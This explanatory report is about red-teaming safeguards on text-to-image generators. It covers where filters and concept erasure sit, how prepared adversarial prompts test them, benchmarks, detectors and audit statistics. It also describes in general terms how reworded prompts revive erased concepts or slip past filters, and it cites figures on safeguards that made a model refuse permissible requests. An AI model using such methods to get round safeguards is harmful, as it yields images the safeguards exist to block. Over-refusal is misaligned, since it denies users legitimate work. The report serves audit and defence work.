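# Model-agnostic red-teaming of image generators: what can be prepared before the target is known, and how well it transfers

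## Image generators, their safeguards, and what a tester can see

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Companies that offer these models as services or for download usually add safeguards against unwanted pictures, such as nudity, gore, invented scenes with real people, and imitations of a living painter's work. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking these safeguards to find where they fail. Attacks on image generators rely largely on wording, and an adversarial prompt is one that a tester has built or chosen to make a model produce a picture its safeguards are meant to prevent.

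A red team normally starts with a target, meaning a model together with its safeguards, and tests it until it finds a failure. In model-agnostic red-teaming, the tester chooses the prompts, image detectors and pass rules before the target is known, then runs the finished set on the target once it is. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) described this idea for diffusion models, the type of generator used in most of the research, and tried it on models from which other researchers had supposedly removed nudity or violence. What such a test can find depends on where in the system a safeguard sits.

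### From prompt to picture

Researchers have based most of their attacks and defences on Stable Diffusion, an open model, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder.

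The text encoder converts the prompt into arrays of numbers that guide the rest of the generation. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. *CoCoNO* (2024) names T5, a pure language model, as another option. The choice of encoder can affect whether a prompt that works on one generator also works on the next. Some models combine encoders. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of Stable Diffusion with a second one. FLUX.2, an open-weight family from Black Forest Labs, went back to a single encoder, the language model Mistral Small 3.1, according to *Welcome FLUX.2* (Xu, Gu and colleagues). An encoder can run without the rest of the generator, so anyone with a copy can compute the numbers for a prompt without generating a picture. This makes encoders valuable to a tester who does not yet have a target.

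Image generation starts from random noise. In Stable Diffusion, the noise fills a compressed representation of the image rather than a grid of pixels, which saves computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this method. At each step, the denoising network estimates how much of the current array is noise, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, put the usual number of steps at around 50. The encoded prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers, which link regions of the image to particular words. The same prompt produces a different image when the starting noise changes, so it can fail to produce a forbidden image on one run and succeed on the next.

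Left to itself the network follows the prompt only loosely. The program therefore asks for two estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = E(nothing) + s × (E(prompt) − E(nothing))

Here E is the network's noise estimate under a given text, and s, the guidance scale, is a number above 1. A larger s makes the image follow the prompt more closely. This method is called classifier-free guidance, and several safeguards are small changes to its formula. After the last step, the decoder expands the compressed array into the finished image.

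Newer generators differ from this scheme in some ways. Black Forest Labs (2026) describes FLUX.2 [dev] as a rectified flow transformer with 32 billion parameters. A flow model also turns noise into a picture in steps, but its network learns which direction to move at each step, while Stable Diffusion's network learns to predict the noise. The 4o image generation that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

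### Where the safeguards sit

A prompt filter acts before any denoising. It can be a list of banned words, a classifier, or a chat model that declines to pass the request on. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* listed both chat refusals and prompt classifiers in 2023. Filters that look for offensive words miss many prompts that produce inappropriate images. Schramowski and colleagues built a benchmark, I2P, from 4,703 real users' prompts that were likely to produce such images. Only 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic by an automatic score, but 39% of the images that unprotected Stable Diffusion made from the prompts were inappropriate according to the study's classifiers.

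The next place to add a safeguard is the guidance line. A negative prompt names something unwanted, and the program replaces E(nothing) with E(unwanted), so each step moves towards the harbour and away from Van Gogh. SD-NP, one of the safeguarded models in the tests by Hsu and colleagues, is Stable Diffusion with a negative prompt.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is Stable Diffusion modified to steer sampling away from a written list of unwanted concepts. It keeps E(nothing) and adds a third estimate, conditioned on that list. It then subtracts a multiple of this estimate's difference from E(nothing), but only in the components where the prompt would move the picture towards the list. Schramowski and colleagues, who introduced SLD, published four strengths, and Hsu and colleagues used the upper three: SLD-Medium, SLD-Strong and SLD-Max. Medium starts steering after the first 10 steps so that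 the composition can form, Strong starts after the first 7, and Max steers from the first step. On I2P, the share of inappropriate images fell from 39% to 19% with Medium, 13% with Strong and 9% with Max. A negative prompt reduced it to 18%, about the same as Medium. The 9% figure is hard to interpret because Schramowski and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about the same size for their own classifiers.

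Settings of this kind are specific to a sampling method. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) is about generators that finish in a few steps. One existing guidance method acts only during the first fifth of the sampling process. In a four-step run, that fifth contains no steps, so the safeguard does nothing until someone retunes it.

Fine-tuning moves the subtraction into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built ESD, or Erased Stable Diffusion, a copy of Stable Diffusion that they trained to steer away from one named concept. They kept a second copy frozen as a teacher. On a half-denoised picture the frozen copy supplies one estimate with the concept and one without, and training pulls the other copy's estimate for "Van Gogh" towards this value:

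E(nothing) − η × (E(Van Gogh) − E(nothing))

The factor η sets the strength. The method needs only the concept's name, not pictures, and its inventors ran it for 1,000 updates. Afterwards, the painter's name steers the model away from his style without a negative prompt.

ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and removes a painter's style when the prompt names the painter. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and removes traces of the style everywhere, including from pictures in the manner of other artists. A prompt that describes thick, swirling brushwork without naming the painter is therefore a fair test of ESD-u's advertised effect, but ESD-x was never meant to handle it.

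Concept removal, or concept erasure, refers to any method that stops a model from depicting a chosen concept, whether it changes the model's weights or its sampling. Kim and Qi list fine-tuning, interventions during sampling, and closed-form edits, which compute the new weights in a single calculation. ESD is still used as a baseline, including in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which extends concept removal to flow models.

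Gandikota and colleagues argue for erasing a concept by changing the model's weights, partly because users can tamper with a separate filter once the code is public. Users could easily disable the filter on finished images that came with Stable Diffusion's first version. Version 2.0 was trained on data without explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, but the I2P prompts still drew 417 images with exposed body parts from it, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues argue that erasure takes little compute and can't simply be switched off. Hsu and colleagues asked whether wording alone can bring the erased concept back. A safeguard that resists tampering may still fail against reworded prompts, and vice versa.

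The last safeguard in the chain is a filter on the finished image, which users of a commercial service cannot access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a full stack of safeguards: a policy check before the request reaches the image model, a monitor that checks all text and images going in, and the same monitor on the image coming out. OpenAI tested the stack with prompts it had written to provoke violations. With the larger of the two 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe image, the stack blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a violating image that the user would have seen. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had announced a successor to the 2.5 models.

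Those totals combine very different results. For political content, 90.4% of the answers were safe images, so blocking contributed little. For sexual content, only 10.4% were safe images, and another 89.1% were blocked. A low final rate can therefore depend almost entirely on the filters. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using its own fixed set of prompts and automatic labels that it says may contain errors. The figures don't separate blocks made before an image was generated from those made after.

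Each added layer can also make the system refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports results from an automatic test built from thousands of adversarial conversations by human red-teamers. With only prompt and output blocking, the test found no violation in 95.5% of cases. Adding chat refusals raised this to 97.1%, but the score for not refusing permissible requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

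### What a tester can see

Someone who types prompts into a service can't see these layers directly and has to guess at them from the images. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* ran the same benchmark on two closed generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, and rated 52% and 40% of the results as safe, respectively. These scores are fairly close, but the two services may be failing in quite different ways. The report concluded that Nano Banana Pro quietly rewrites risky prompts into milder ones, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets the harmful image through.

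How much a tester still has to guess depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into the levels below. The paper covers AI systems in general, and the examples here apply its categories to image generators where possible.

| Access | What the tester has | A test it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and study outputs, nothing more | Run a fixed set of prompts and score the images |
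| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as input embeddings, activations or sampling probabilities | Search for prompts with the sampling probabilities as a guide, on a model that exposes them |
| De facto white-box | Can run any procedure on the model indirectly, but cannot copy its parameters | Fine-tune the model on the developer's premises to see whether an erased style returns |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Use gradients to find the prompt that best revives an erased style |
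| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Search the training pictures for the concept in question |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels of access, since someone can hold the complete training data and still be unable to send the model a prompt. It helps testers explain behaviour that the other kinds of access only reveal. Schramowski and colleagues found that unprotected Stable Diffusion produced nude images over 75% of the time for a neutral phrase about people from Japan, against an average of 35% for the same phrase across 50 countries. Because the training data was public, they could also search it, and the same phrase returned almost exclusively inappropriate material.

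Testers can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading its files. The public page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* lists the text encoder, the tokenizer (which splits a prompt into the units the encoder reads), the main network and the scheduler for the denoising steps as separate folders, available to anyone who accepts the licence conditions. A tester can take out one component, study it and put it back. Testers can't do this with a closed service, and Casper and colleagues note that a black-box tester cannot even examine an input or output filter separately from the model it protects.

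### Black-box is not the same as model-agnostic

"Black-box" describes what the tester can see of the target, not how the tester uses its outputs, though writers often confuse the term with "model-agnostic". Many black-box methods rely heavily on those outputs. Zhang and colleagues even define a black-box attack as one in which the attacker uses the model's outputs to deduce information and create the attack. Such a tester sends a prompt, looks at the result, changes the prompt and tries again. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but its product is fitted to one target just as it would be if the tester had used them, so "adaptive test" is a better name for it.

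A model-agnostic test is completed before the first query, without using the target's internals or its answers. It needs only black-box access and will often be run that way, but a tester can also run it on a model whose weights they have on their own computer. Preparing the test can still involve other models. Ring-A-Bell, for example, computes its prompts with a text encoder to which the tester has full access, and which may or may not resemble the target's own.

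The Ring-A-Bell paper reports both kinds of test. Hsu and colleagues ran their prepared prompts on ESD, SLD and SD-NP without changing them for each model. For Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and other online services, they altered prompts that the filters would otherwise have stopped, and counted how many alterations each service required. The tests on the services were still black-box, but they show what a persistent user could achieve starting from the prepared prompts, so they should not count as evidence of what those prompts achieve on their own.

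### Success rate and transfer rate

The success rate is the share of test prompts that yield a forbidden image under a stated scoring rule, and it depends on that rule as much as on the prompts. Hsu and colleagues generate one image per prompt from a fixed random seed and use an automatic detector to decide whether it is forbidden. A tester who generates ten images per prompt and counts the prompt as a success if any of them is forbidden will usually report a higher rate for the same model.

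The transfer rate is the share of prompts successful on one model that also succeed on another. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts meant to bring out Van Gogh's style in models that should no longer produce it. Of these, 40 succeed on model A, 15 on model B, and 10 on both. The success rates are 40% for A and 15% for B. The transfer rate from A to B is 10 out of 40, or 25%, while the rate from B to A is 10 out of 15, or 67%. A transfer rate can therefore be interpreted only if its direction is stated.

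## The case for testing without access to the model's internals

An auditor might ask to see a system's training data, its training procedure, the design of the untrained network, or the finished model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare these options for AI systems in general and conclude that auditors should always get at least black-box access to the finished model, though they don't claim that this is always enough.

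They list as a merit that black-box audits are "model agnostic", meaning that the auditor does not look inside the system. This report uses the term more narrowly, to exclude adaptive tests. Some of the advantages below apply to any black-box test, and others only to tests finished before the target is known.

### Testing what users get

The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm. Documents about how a developer built an image generator may point to a weakness but can't show how the released version handles a particular prompt. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights could also inspect every component.

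On a commercial service, a tester's query goes through the same filters as a customer's request. OpenAI's figures for sexual content suggest that testing the generator alone would count many failures that customers never see.

Casper and colleagues object that the tester gets one result for all the layers together and can't trace a fault to any one of them. This matters if another company offers the same generator with weaker filters, because testers can infer little about the new service from the earlier result. But the combined result is the right one to measure when testing whether a customer of this service can get a forbidden picture today.

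Queries also let a tester try requests that no user has made yet. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its rules require auditors to use data from a tool's past use and allow test data only when there isn't enough historical data. An image generator audited only on past prompts could pass because nobody had yet tried the wording that makes it fail.

### Working without the developer's permission

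Anyone with an account can send prompts. Cen and Alur note that regulators, journalists and non-profit groups sometimes audit a company without notifying it. This makes the tester more independent and gives the developer less chance to prepare. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can change the model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A private, prepared test set protects against this the first time it is run.

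It offers much less protection afterwards, because the provider has by then received every prompt. An uninvited tester also has to wait for the release. Cen and Alur list testing before deployment as an advantage of black-box access, but only testers the developer lets in can do it. Anyone who wants to stop a bad launch, rather than report on it, will need the developer's cooperation or a regulator's order.

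### Putting the same test to many models

Text-to-image services have very different internals, but they all take a written prompt and return an image, so a tester can send each of them the same prompts and score the images by the same rule. Cen and Alur see this as perhaps the main benefit of a model-agnostic audit. The auditor doesn't need a new procedure when a developer changes the architecture, as long as the input and output types stay the same, and doesn't need the technical skill that a model-specific audit often requires.

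Adaptive tests are harder to compare. If a tester makes 50 attempts on one service and 500 on another, the results partly measure the tester's effort.

A fixed set of prompts has its own bias, however. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box results depend entirely on the inputs that evaluators choose. Suppose a tester uses CLIP to compute 100 prompts meant to bring back Van Gogh's style. On model A, which also uses CLIP, 30 succeed, but on model B, which uses T5, only 5 do. Model B may have the better safeguard, or the prompts may fail because they were computed for a different encoder.

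The tester can reduce this problem by adding plain requests and prompts written by people, and by reporting the results for each group separately. If B also does better on the added prompts, the ranking is more believable, though it still applies only to the kinds of prompt in the set.

### Keeping the weights private

Developers are more likely to accept queries than an inspection of the model, and some laws limit what auditors can demand. Cen and Alur cite the California Consumer Privacy Act, which does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires confidentiality in audits. They add that greater access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, and that overly broad access could let bad actors exploit the system's weaknesses.

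Casper and colleagues reply that secrecy is a poor reason to limit auditors to queries, since de facto white-box access doesn't let them copy the model. They are also wary of companies' motives. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

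Such arrangements still need the developer's consent and someone to build them, while outsiders can already query any public service. The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, and Cen and Alur accept that queries miss some things, such as the developer's intentions and working practices. They disagree mainly about how often an auditor needs more than queries. Cen and Alur think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary, because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit to the details of every system. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever closer scrutiny is needed, partly because ordinary test sets miss some failures.

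### Repeating the test after an update

A prepared test is easy to run again, because an AI system will process the same queries as often as the auditor likes. Cen and Alur contrast this with an audit of human recruiters, in which the auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, give them applications to judge, and trust them not to behave better than usual. The provider of a hosted AI service can still change it the day after a test or treat a suspicious account differently, so Cen and Alur go too far for such services when they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice.

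Each repetition also makes the test less informative. Suppose 20 of 100 Van Gogh prompts succeed in March but only 2 in June. The developer may have improved the safeguard or blocked those particular prompts. To find out which, the tester can write 200 prompts at the start, split them at random, and send only half in March. If about 2 of the unused 100 succeed in June, the safeguard has probably improved. If about 20 succeed, the developer has probably blocked only the prompts it had seen.

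The unused half works only once, so regular testing needs a steady supply of new prompts. Even new prompts will miss failures that a tester could find only by reacting to the target's outputs.

### Account bans, silent changes and cost

A service's terms may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, and the provider can suspend an account that repeatedly sends suspicious prompts. If a suspension comes after 60 of 300 prompts, counting the other 240 as safe would overstate the service's safety, so the tester should report them as not run.

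Account suspension is also a safeguard, and a persistent abuser would face it too. A tester can ask the provider for an exemption, but then the provider knows which account to watch, and the test no longer covers suspension.

Providers can change a filter without renaming the model. If a tester tries two services in different weeks, a filter change in between may look like a difference between the services. Testing all the services over the same days helps, as does repeating a small set of control prompts at the start and end. A model on the tester's own computer doesn't change in this way, but testing it there leaves out any filters that a hosted version adds.

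Cen and Alur consider black-box audits less demanding than the alternatives, and with a prepared prompt set the tester can at least calculate the cost in advance. Testing 4 services with 300 prompts and 10 images per prompt requires 12,000 images. At an assumed price of 4 cents per image, one run costs $480, and monthly runs cost $5,760 a year. Checking the images may cost more than generating them, since one person spending 5 seconds on each image would need almost 17 hours per run.

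### Images that are illegal to make

A red team that gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse images could be committing a crime in the UK. The law forbids people to create, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office wrote that companies were legally blocked from testing for this material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Most companies have had to use indirect and imperfect methods instead, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the UK's AI Security Institute.

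Parliament has since created a legal route to direct testing through sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. The sections allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences, including those involving child abuse images, extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. The testing must aim to find out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to do so.

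These sections protect a tester only if regulations create the defence and the minister grants an authorisation. Parliament has to approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The regulations may impose fees and set conditions, and may make breaking those conditions an offence punishable with a fine.

Most outside testers are unlikely to qualify, because AISI describes a scheme for "a small number of organisations". The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples. AISI planned to design the conditions with the Home Office, after consulting outside experts, to prevent leaks of sensitive material, make clear what testers may do, and protect researchers' wellbeing.

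The Act also creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator that someone has made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The official text still marks this offence as not in force. Once it is, a researcher could break the law just by downloading a suspect model, unless a defence applies. The Act's defences include work to prevent or investigate crime.

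Testers without authorisation have to leave child abuse imagery out of their test sets. If they publish an overall success rate, they should say that it excludes this category. Even authorised tests before release will miss some risks, since offenders can retrain an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI warns that checks on base models before deployment cannot fully prevent misuse.

### Which questions queries can answer

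A single forbidden image proves that a failure exists, provided the tester has kept the prompt, settings and date. Estimating a failure rate takes more planning. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. As in court, the auditor starts from a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence.

Suppose a developer claims that Van Gogh's style returns on no more than 2% of prompts of a certain kind. A tester draws 200 such prompts at random and generates one image from each. If the true rate is 2%, the tester should expect 4 images in Van Gogh's style, and the chance of 8 or more is just under 5%. So a tester who rejects the claim only when 8 or more images show the style will reject a true claim less than 5% of the time.

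Suppose a regulator presumes that the rate is 2% or higher and requires the developer to prove otherwise. At the same 5% level, the developer needs zero successes, because a model with a rate of exactly 2% produces one or none about 9% of the time, more than the 5% allowed. If the test produces 1 to 7 successes, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. A regulator should therefore assign that burden before the test. New York's rules for hiring tools leave such matters open. They call for statistically significant data but, as Cen and Alur point out, don't clarify key elements of that requirement.

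The guide below assumes that the tester can only send prompts and look at the images.

| Question | Can queries answer it? | What the tester needs, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can this service produce a forbidden image? | Yes, if the test finds one | The prompt, image, settings and date; finding none does not prove that the service is safe |
| Which of several services does best? | Yes, for the kinds of prompt in the set | The same prompts, number of images and scoring rule for each, over the same days |
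| Did an update make the safeguards worse? | Yes | Saved results from the old version, and some prompts that the provider has never seen |
| Is the failure rate above a stated limit? | Yes, for a defined kind of prompt | A random sample, a threshold and a burden of proof, all fixed beforehand |
| Which safeguard stopped a prompt? | Usually not on a closed service | Separate access to the filters and the generator |
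| Has the model lost a concept completely? | No | Access to the weights, and even then the answer may be uncertain |
| Did the developer take reasonable care? | No | Documents and internal test results |
| Can the model produce child abuse images? | Not lawfully in the UK without a legal defence | Regulations that create the defence, and the minister's authorisation |

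## Preparing prompts, image detectors and pass rules in advance

A tester can settle most of the test before knowing the target, and each choice affects what the final percentage means. The tester has to wait to settle other matters, such as what the target's rules forbid and how many images one account can make.

### Harm categories

The tester first lists the kinds of picture that count as failures, often drawing on developers' usage policies. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of seven image platforms and technology companies and identified six categories, divided into 14 subcategories. The six are pornography, violence, disturbing material, illegal activity, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, combines developers' policies with categories from earlier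 research.

Testers can define each content category in advance, ideally with sample pictures that do and don't qualify, but they can't yet know whether the target is supposed to refuse every category. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits, and services differ on political figures and artistic nudity. One solution is to mark some categories as conditional and score them only if the target's policy forbids them. Testers may drop a conditional category after reading the policy, but only before they see the images.

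### Where the prompts come from

I2P (inappropriate image prompts) contains 4,703 prompts from real users, covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues described these categories with 26 keywords and searched for each on Lexica, a site that stores Stable Diffusion images with their prompts. They took the prompts of the top 250 images for each keyword and removed duplicates. The search matched keywords to images rather than to prompt text, so it could find prompts that contain no offensive words.

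I2P contains prompts that real people typed, but all of them come from Stable Diffusion users in 2022 or earlier. The prompts also often fail to produce risky images. When Zhang and colleagues compared six prompt sets, 32% of the images made from I2P prompts were risky, the lowest share of the six.

Adversarial Nibbler was a public competition to find prompts that look safe but produce harmful images. Its first round ran from July to October 2023 (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without learning which model had made each image. They could then revise the prompt or submit it with a harmful image. The 214 participants tried 12,087 different prompts, and 88 participants submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs.

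One enthusiast submitted about 37% of those pairs. Quaye and colleagues limited this person's share in their analyses, and a tester who samples from the collection should do the same. Otherwise one person's ideas will be overrepresented in the test.

The Nibbler prompts are adaptive with respect to the five models in the competition, because participants saw those models' outputs. A test that uses the prompts on any other model can still be model-agnostic, because they were finished beforehand.

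T2I-RiskyPrompt, from October 2025, has 6,432 prompts. Zhang and colleagues took many of them from older sets, wrote new ones for copyright and illegal activity, and had GPT-4o clarify the wording. They then ran the prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and people removed prompts whose images lacked the intended content. In the comparison of six sets, this one produced the highest share of risky images, 74%.

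Clear wording also makes prompts easier to block. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a keyword filter cut the success rate of the T2I-RiskyPrompt set from 79% to 12%. The same researchers wrote the keyword list to fit the benchmark's categories, so another filter might block fewer prompts. Still, a target that passes on these prompts may only be good at detecting plainly worded requests. I2P and Nibbler prompts are a better test of how it handles less obvious wording.

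Selecting prompts on particular models also biases the results against those models. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest success rate of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, at 92%, and they concluded that more capable generators tend to be riskier. Some of that 92% must come from using Stable Diffusion 3 to select the prompts. But two other recent models, HiDream and Janus Pro, were not used in the selection and still reached 90% and 89%, so the conclusion is probably at least partly right. A tester should record which models were used to select the prompts, in case the target turns out to be one of them.

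Another benchmark, T2ISafety, has about 70,000 prompts in 12 categories. Six-CD keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generations are unsafe, according to *InGuard* (2026). This gives stable results but leaves out prompts that produce an unsafe image one time in ten, which matter on a service with millions of users. *InGuard* also notes that existing benchmarks label the type of risk and how often a prompt produces it, but not how severe the result is.

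Public prompt collections overlap. For example, in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) drew more than 1,000 candidate prompts for the Nibbler competition from existing benchmarks. So a tester who combines several collections has to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. For T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to compare each prompt with all the others and discarded any whose similarity to another was above 0.8.

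The tester can finalize the whole prompt list before the target is known, including any prompts computed from a text encoder. The tester can't know whether the developer has already used the public prompts to tune the target's safeguards. I2P has been available since 2022, so a good score on it is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than a good score on new prompts.

### Images per prompt

Because the starting noise varies, a prompt is more likely to succeed when the tester generates more images from it. If each image has the same chance p of being forbidden, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden image in k tries is

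1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.2 and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. The same model would score 20% with one image and 89% with ten.

Published studies differ in k, the number of images generated per prompt. *Prompting4Debugging* (P4D; Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates three and counts the prompt as a success if a detector flags any of them. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) also generates three, but counts a success only if the prompt also gets past a text filter. Hsu and colleagues generate one, which matters when comparing their results for Ring-A-Bell with those for P4D.

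| Study | Images per prompt | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 1 | Share of prompts whose image the detector flags |
| Zhang and colleagues, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 2 | Share of prompts with at least one flagged image |
| Chin and colleagues | 3 | Share of prompts with at least one flagged image |
| Ma and colleagues | 3 | Share of prompts that pass a text filter and give at least one flagged image |
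| Schramowski and colleagues | 10 | Share of all images that the detectors flag |

The formula can't reliably convert one study's figure into another's, because prompts differ in strength. Suppose half of a tester's prompts succeed on 40% of images and the other half never succeed. The average is still 20% per image, but at k = 3 only 39% of the prompts succeed, not the 49% the formula gives. The tester should therefore save the result for every image. If one service allows ten images per prompt and another only three, the tester can then compare the first three from each.

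An average can also hide a few very bad prompts. SLD-Max averaged 9% inappropriate images on I2P, but Schramowski and colleagues expected that if a user tried 25 of the prompts, 60% of the images from the worst one would be inappropriate. Someone choosing a generator for a school might care more about the worst prompt than the average.

### Choosing an image detector

NudeNet is a widely used program for finding nudity in pictures, but researchers have used different rules for what counts. Hsu and colleagues count an image if NudeNet finds an exposed anus, exposed female breasts, or exposed male or female genitals. Schramowski and colleagues count only exposed genitals. Chin and colleagues ignore the body parts and count any image with an overall "unsafe" score above 0.45 as nudity. The same picture of a topless woman is a success for Hsu and colleagues and a failure for Schramowski and colleagues,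 while for Chin and colleagues the result depends on the score.

When a detector looks for listed body parts, its verdict is easy to check because the tester can see which label caused it. But it misses sexual pictures in which every listed part is covered, and it gives a false alarm when it mistakes another shape for a body part. A detector that gives the whole picture a single score may catch what the list leaves out, but it may also flag an ordinary beach scene without showing why. The result also depends on the cut-off for that score, which a tester can set using pictures that people have already labelled but should not change after seeing the target's images.

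Broader categories need other detectors. Q16, a classifier for many kinds of inappropriate image, is a common choice for violence. Zhang and colleagues attached Q16 and a sexual-content filter in turn to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For explicit pornography, the success rate was 98% without a filter, 83% with Q16 and 17% with the sexual-content filter. For bloody images, it was 68% without a filter, 18% with Q16 and 67% with the sexual-content filter. Neither caught many logos. A tester who scored the images with only one of these detectors would have reported the model as safe in a category where it failed most of the time.

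Their own solution was to list the risky elements each prompt's image might contain, then ask a multimodal language model whether the image contained them. They report 91.8% accuracy. This suits a prepared test because testers can write the questions along with the prompts. However, the method checks only for the expected harm, so if a prompt about a weapon unexpectedly produced nudity, the result would count as safe.

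The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the detector. Ma and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and scored it with three automatic judges. The success rate was 57.83% with Gemma, an open model from Google, 45.41% with LLaVA Guard, a model built to judge image safety, and 1.70% with SafeSearch, Google's commercial image-checking service. At least part of the gap arises because SafeSearch mainly detects adult and violent content, while the attack covered 11 categories of harm. The Gemma figure may also be inflated, because the attack used Gemma's output to improve its prompts and so may have favored images that Gemma in particular flags as harmful. Testers should use different detectors for selecting prompts and for scoring the final images.

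### Correcting for detector errors

Detector errors matter most when real failures are rare. Quaye and colleagues compared a group of image classifiers with the majority verdict of five human raters. Harmful images that the classifiers missed made up 9.9% of all images, and safe images that they flagged made up 3.7%. Because most of the images were harmful, the error rates within each group were closer. The classifiers missed about 14% of the harmful images and flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

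Suppose a tester uses classifiers with these error rates on a model that produces Van Gogh's style in 10% of images when it should not. The share they flag is

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true share, s is the share of forbidden images that the classifiers catch, and f is the share of acceptable images that they flag by mistake. With p = 0.10, s = 0.86 and f = 0.13, the classifiers flag about 20% of the images, and more than half of those are false alarms. The tester can turn the formula round to estimate p:

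p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Counting a prompt as a success when any of its images is flagged raises the false alarm rate. With 10 images per prompt (k = 10), a detector that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable images will wrongly flag at least one image in 18% of prompts.

A detector may do better or worse on the target's style of picture than on the pictures used to check it, so its error rates can't be set in advance. The tester can still plan how to measure them, for example by having people check every flagged image and a random sample of 200 unflagged ones.

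Human raters disagree too. Ma and colleagues had three annotators judge 220 prompt-image pairs from their attack on the same model. The success rate was 3.0% if all three had to agree, 12.0% if two were enough, and 36.5% if one was enough. In Adversarial Nibbler, participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 submissions. At least one of the five professional raters agreed in 150 cases, but a majority agreed in only 3. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. A majority rule works well for explicit sexual images, where participants reported 821 submissions and a majority of raters confirmed 769, but it would remove almost all stereotype cases from the test.

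Careful rating takes a lot of time. The Nibbler raters answered several questions about each pair, which took just over five minutes on average. Five ratings for each of 1,518 pairs add up to more than 600 hours of work.

### How certain is a rate from 100 prompts?

Suppose 20 of 100 Van Gogh prompts succeed. Another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty, and works better than simpler formulas when successes are rare:

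[ r + z²/(2n) ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed success rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With r = 0.20 and n = 100, the interval runs from 13% to 29%. If none of the 100 prompts succeeds, it runs from 0% to 3.7%, so a true success rate of 3% isn't ruled out. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many prompts.

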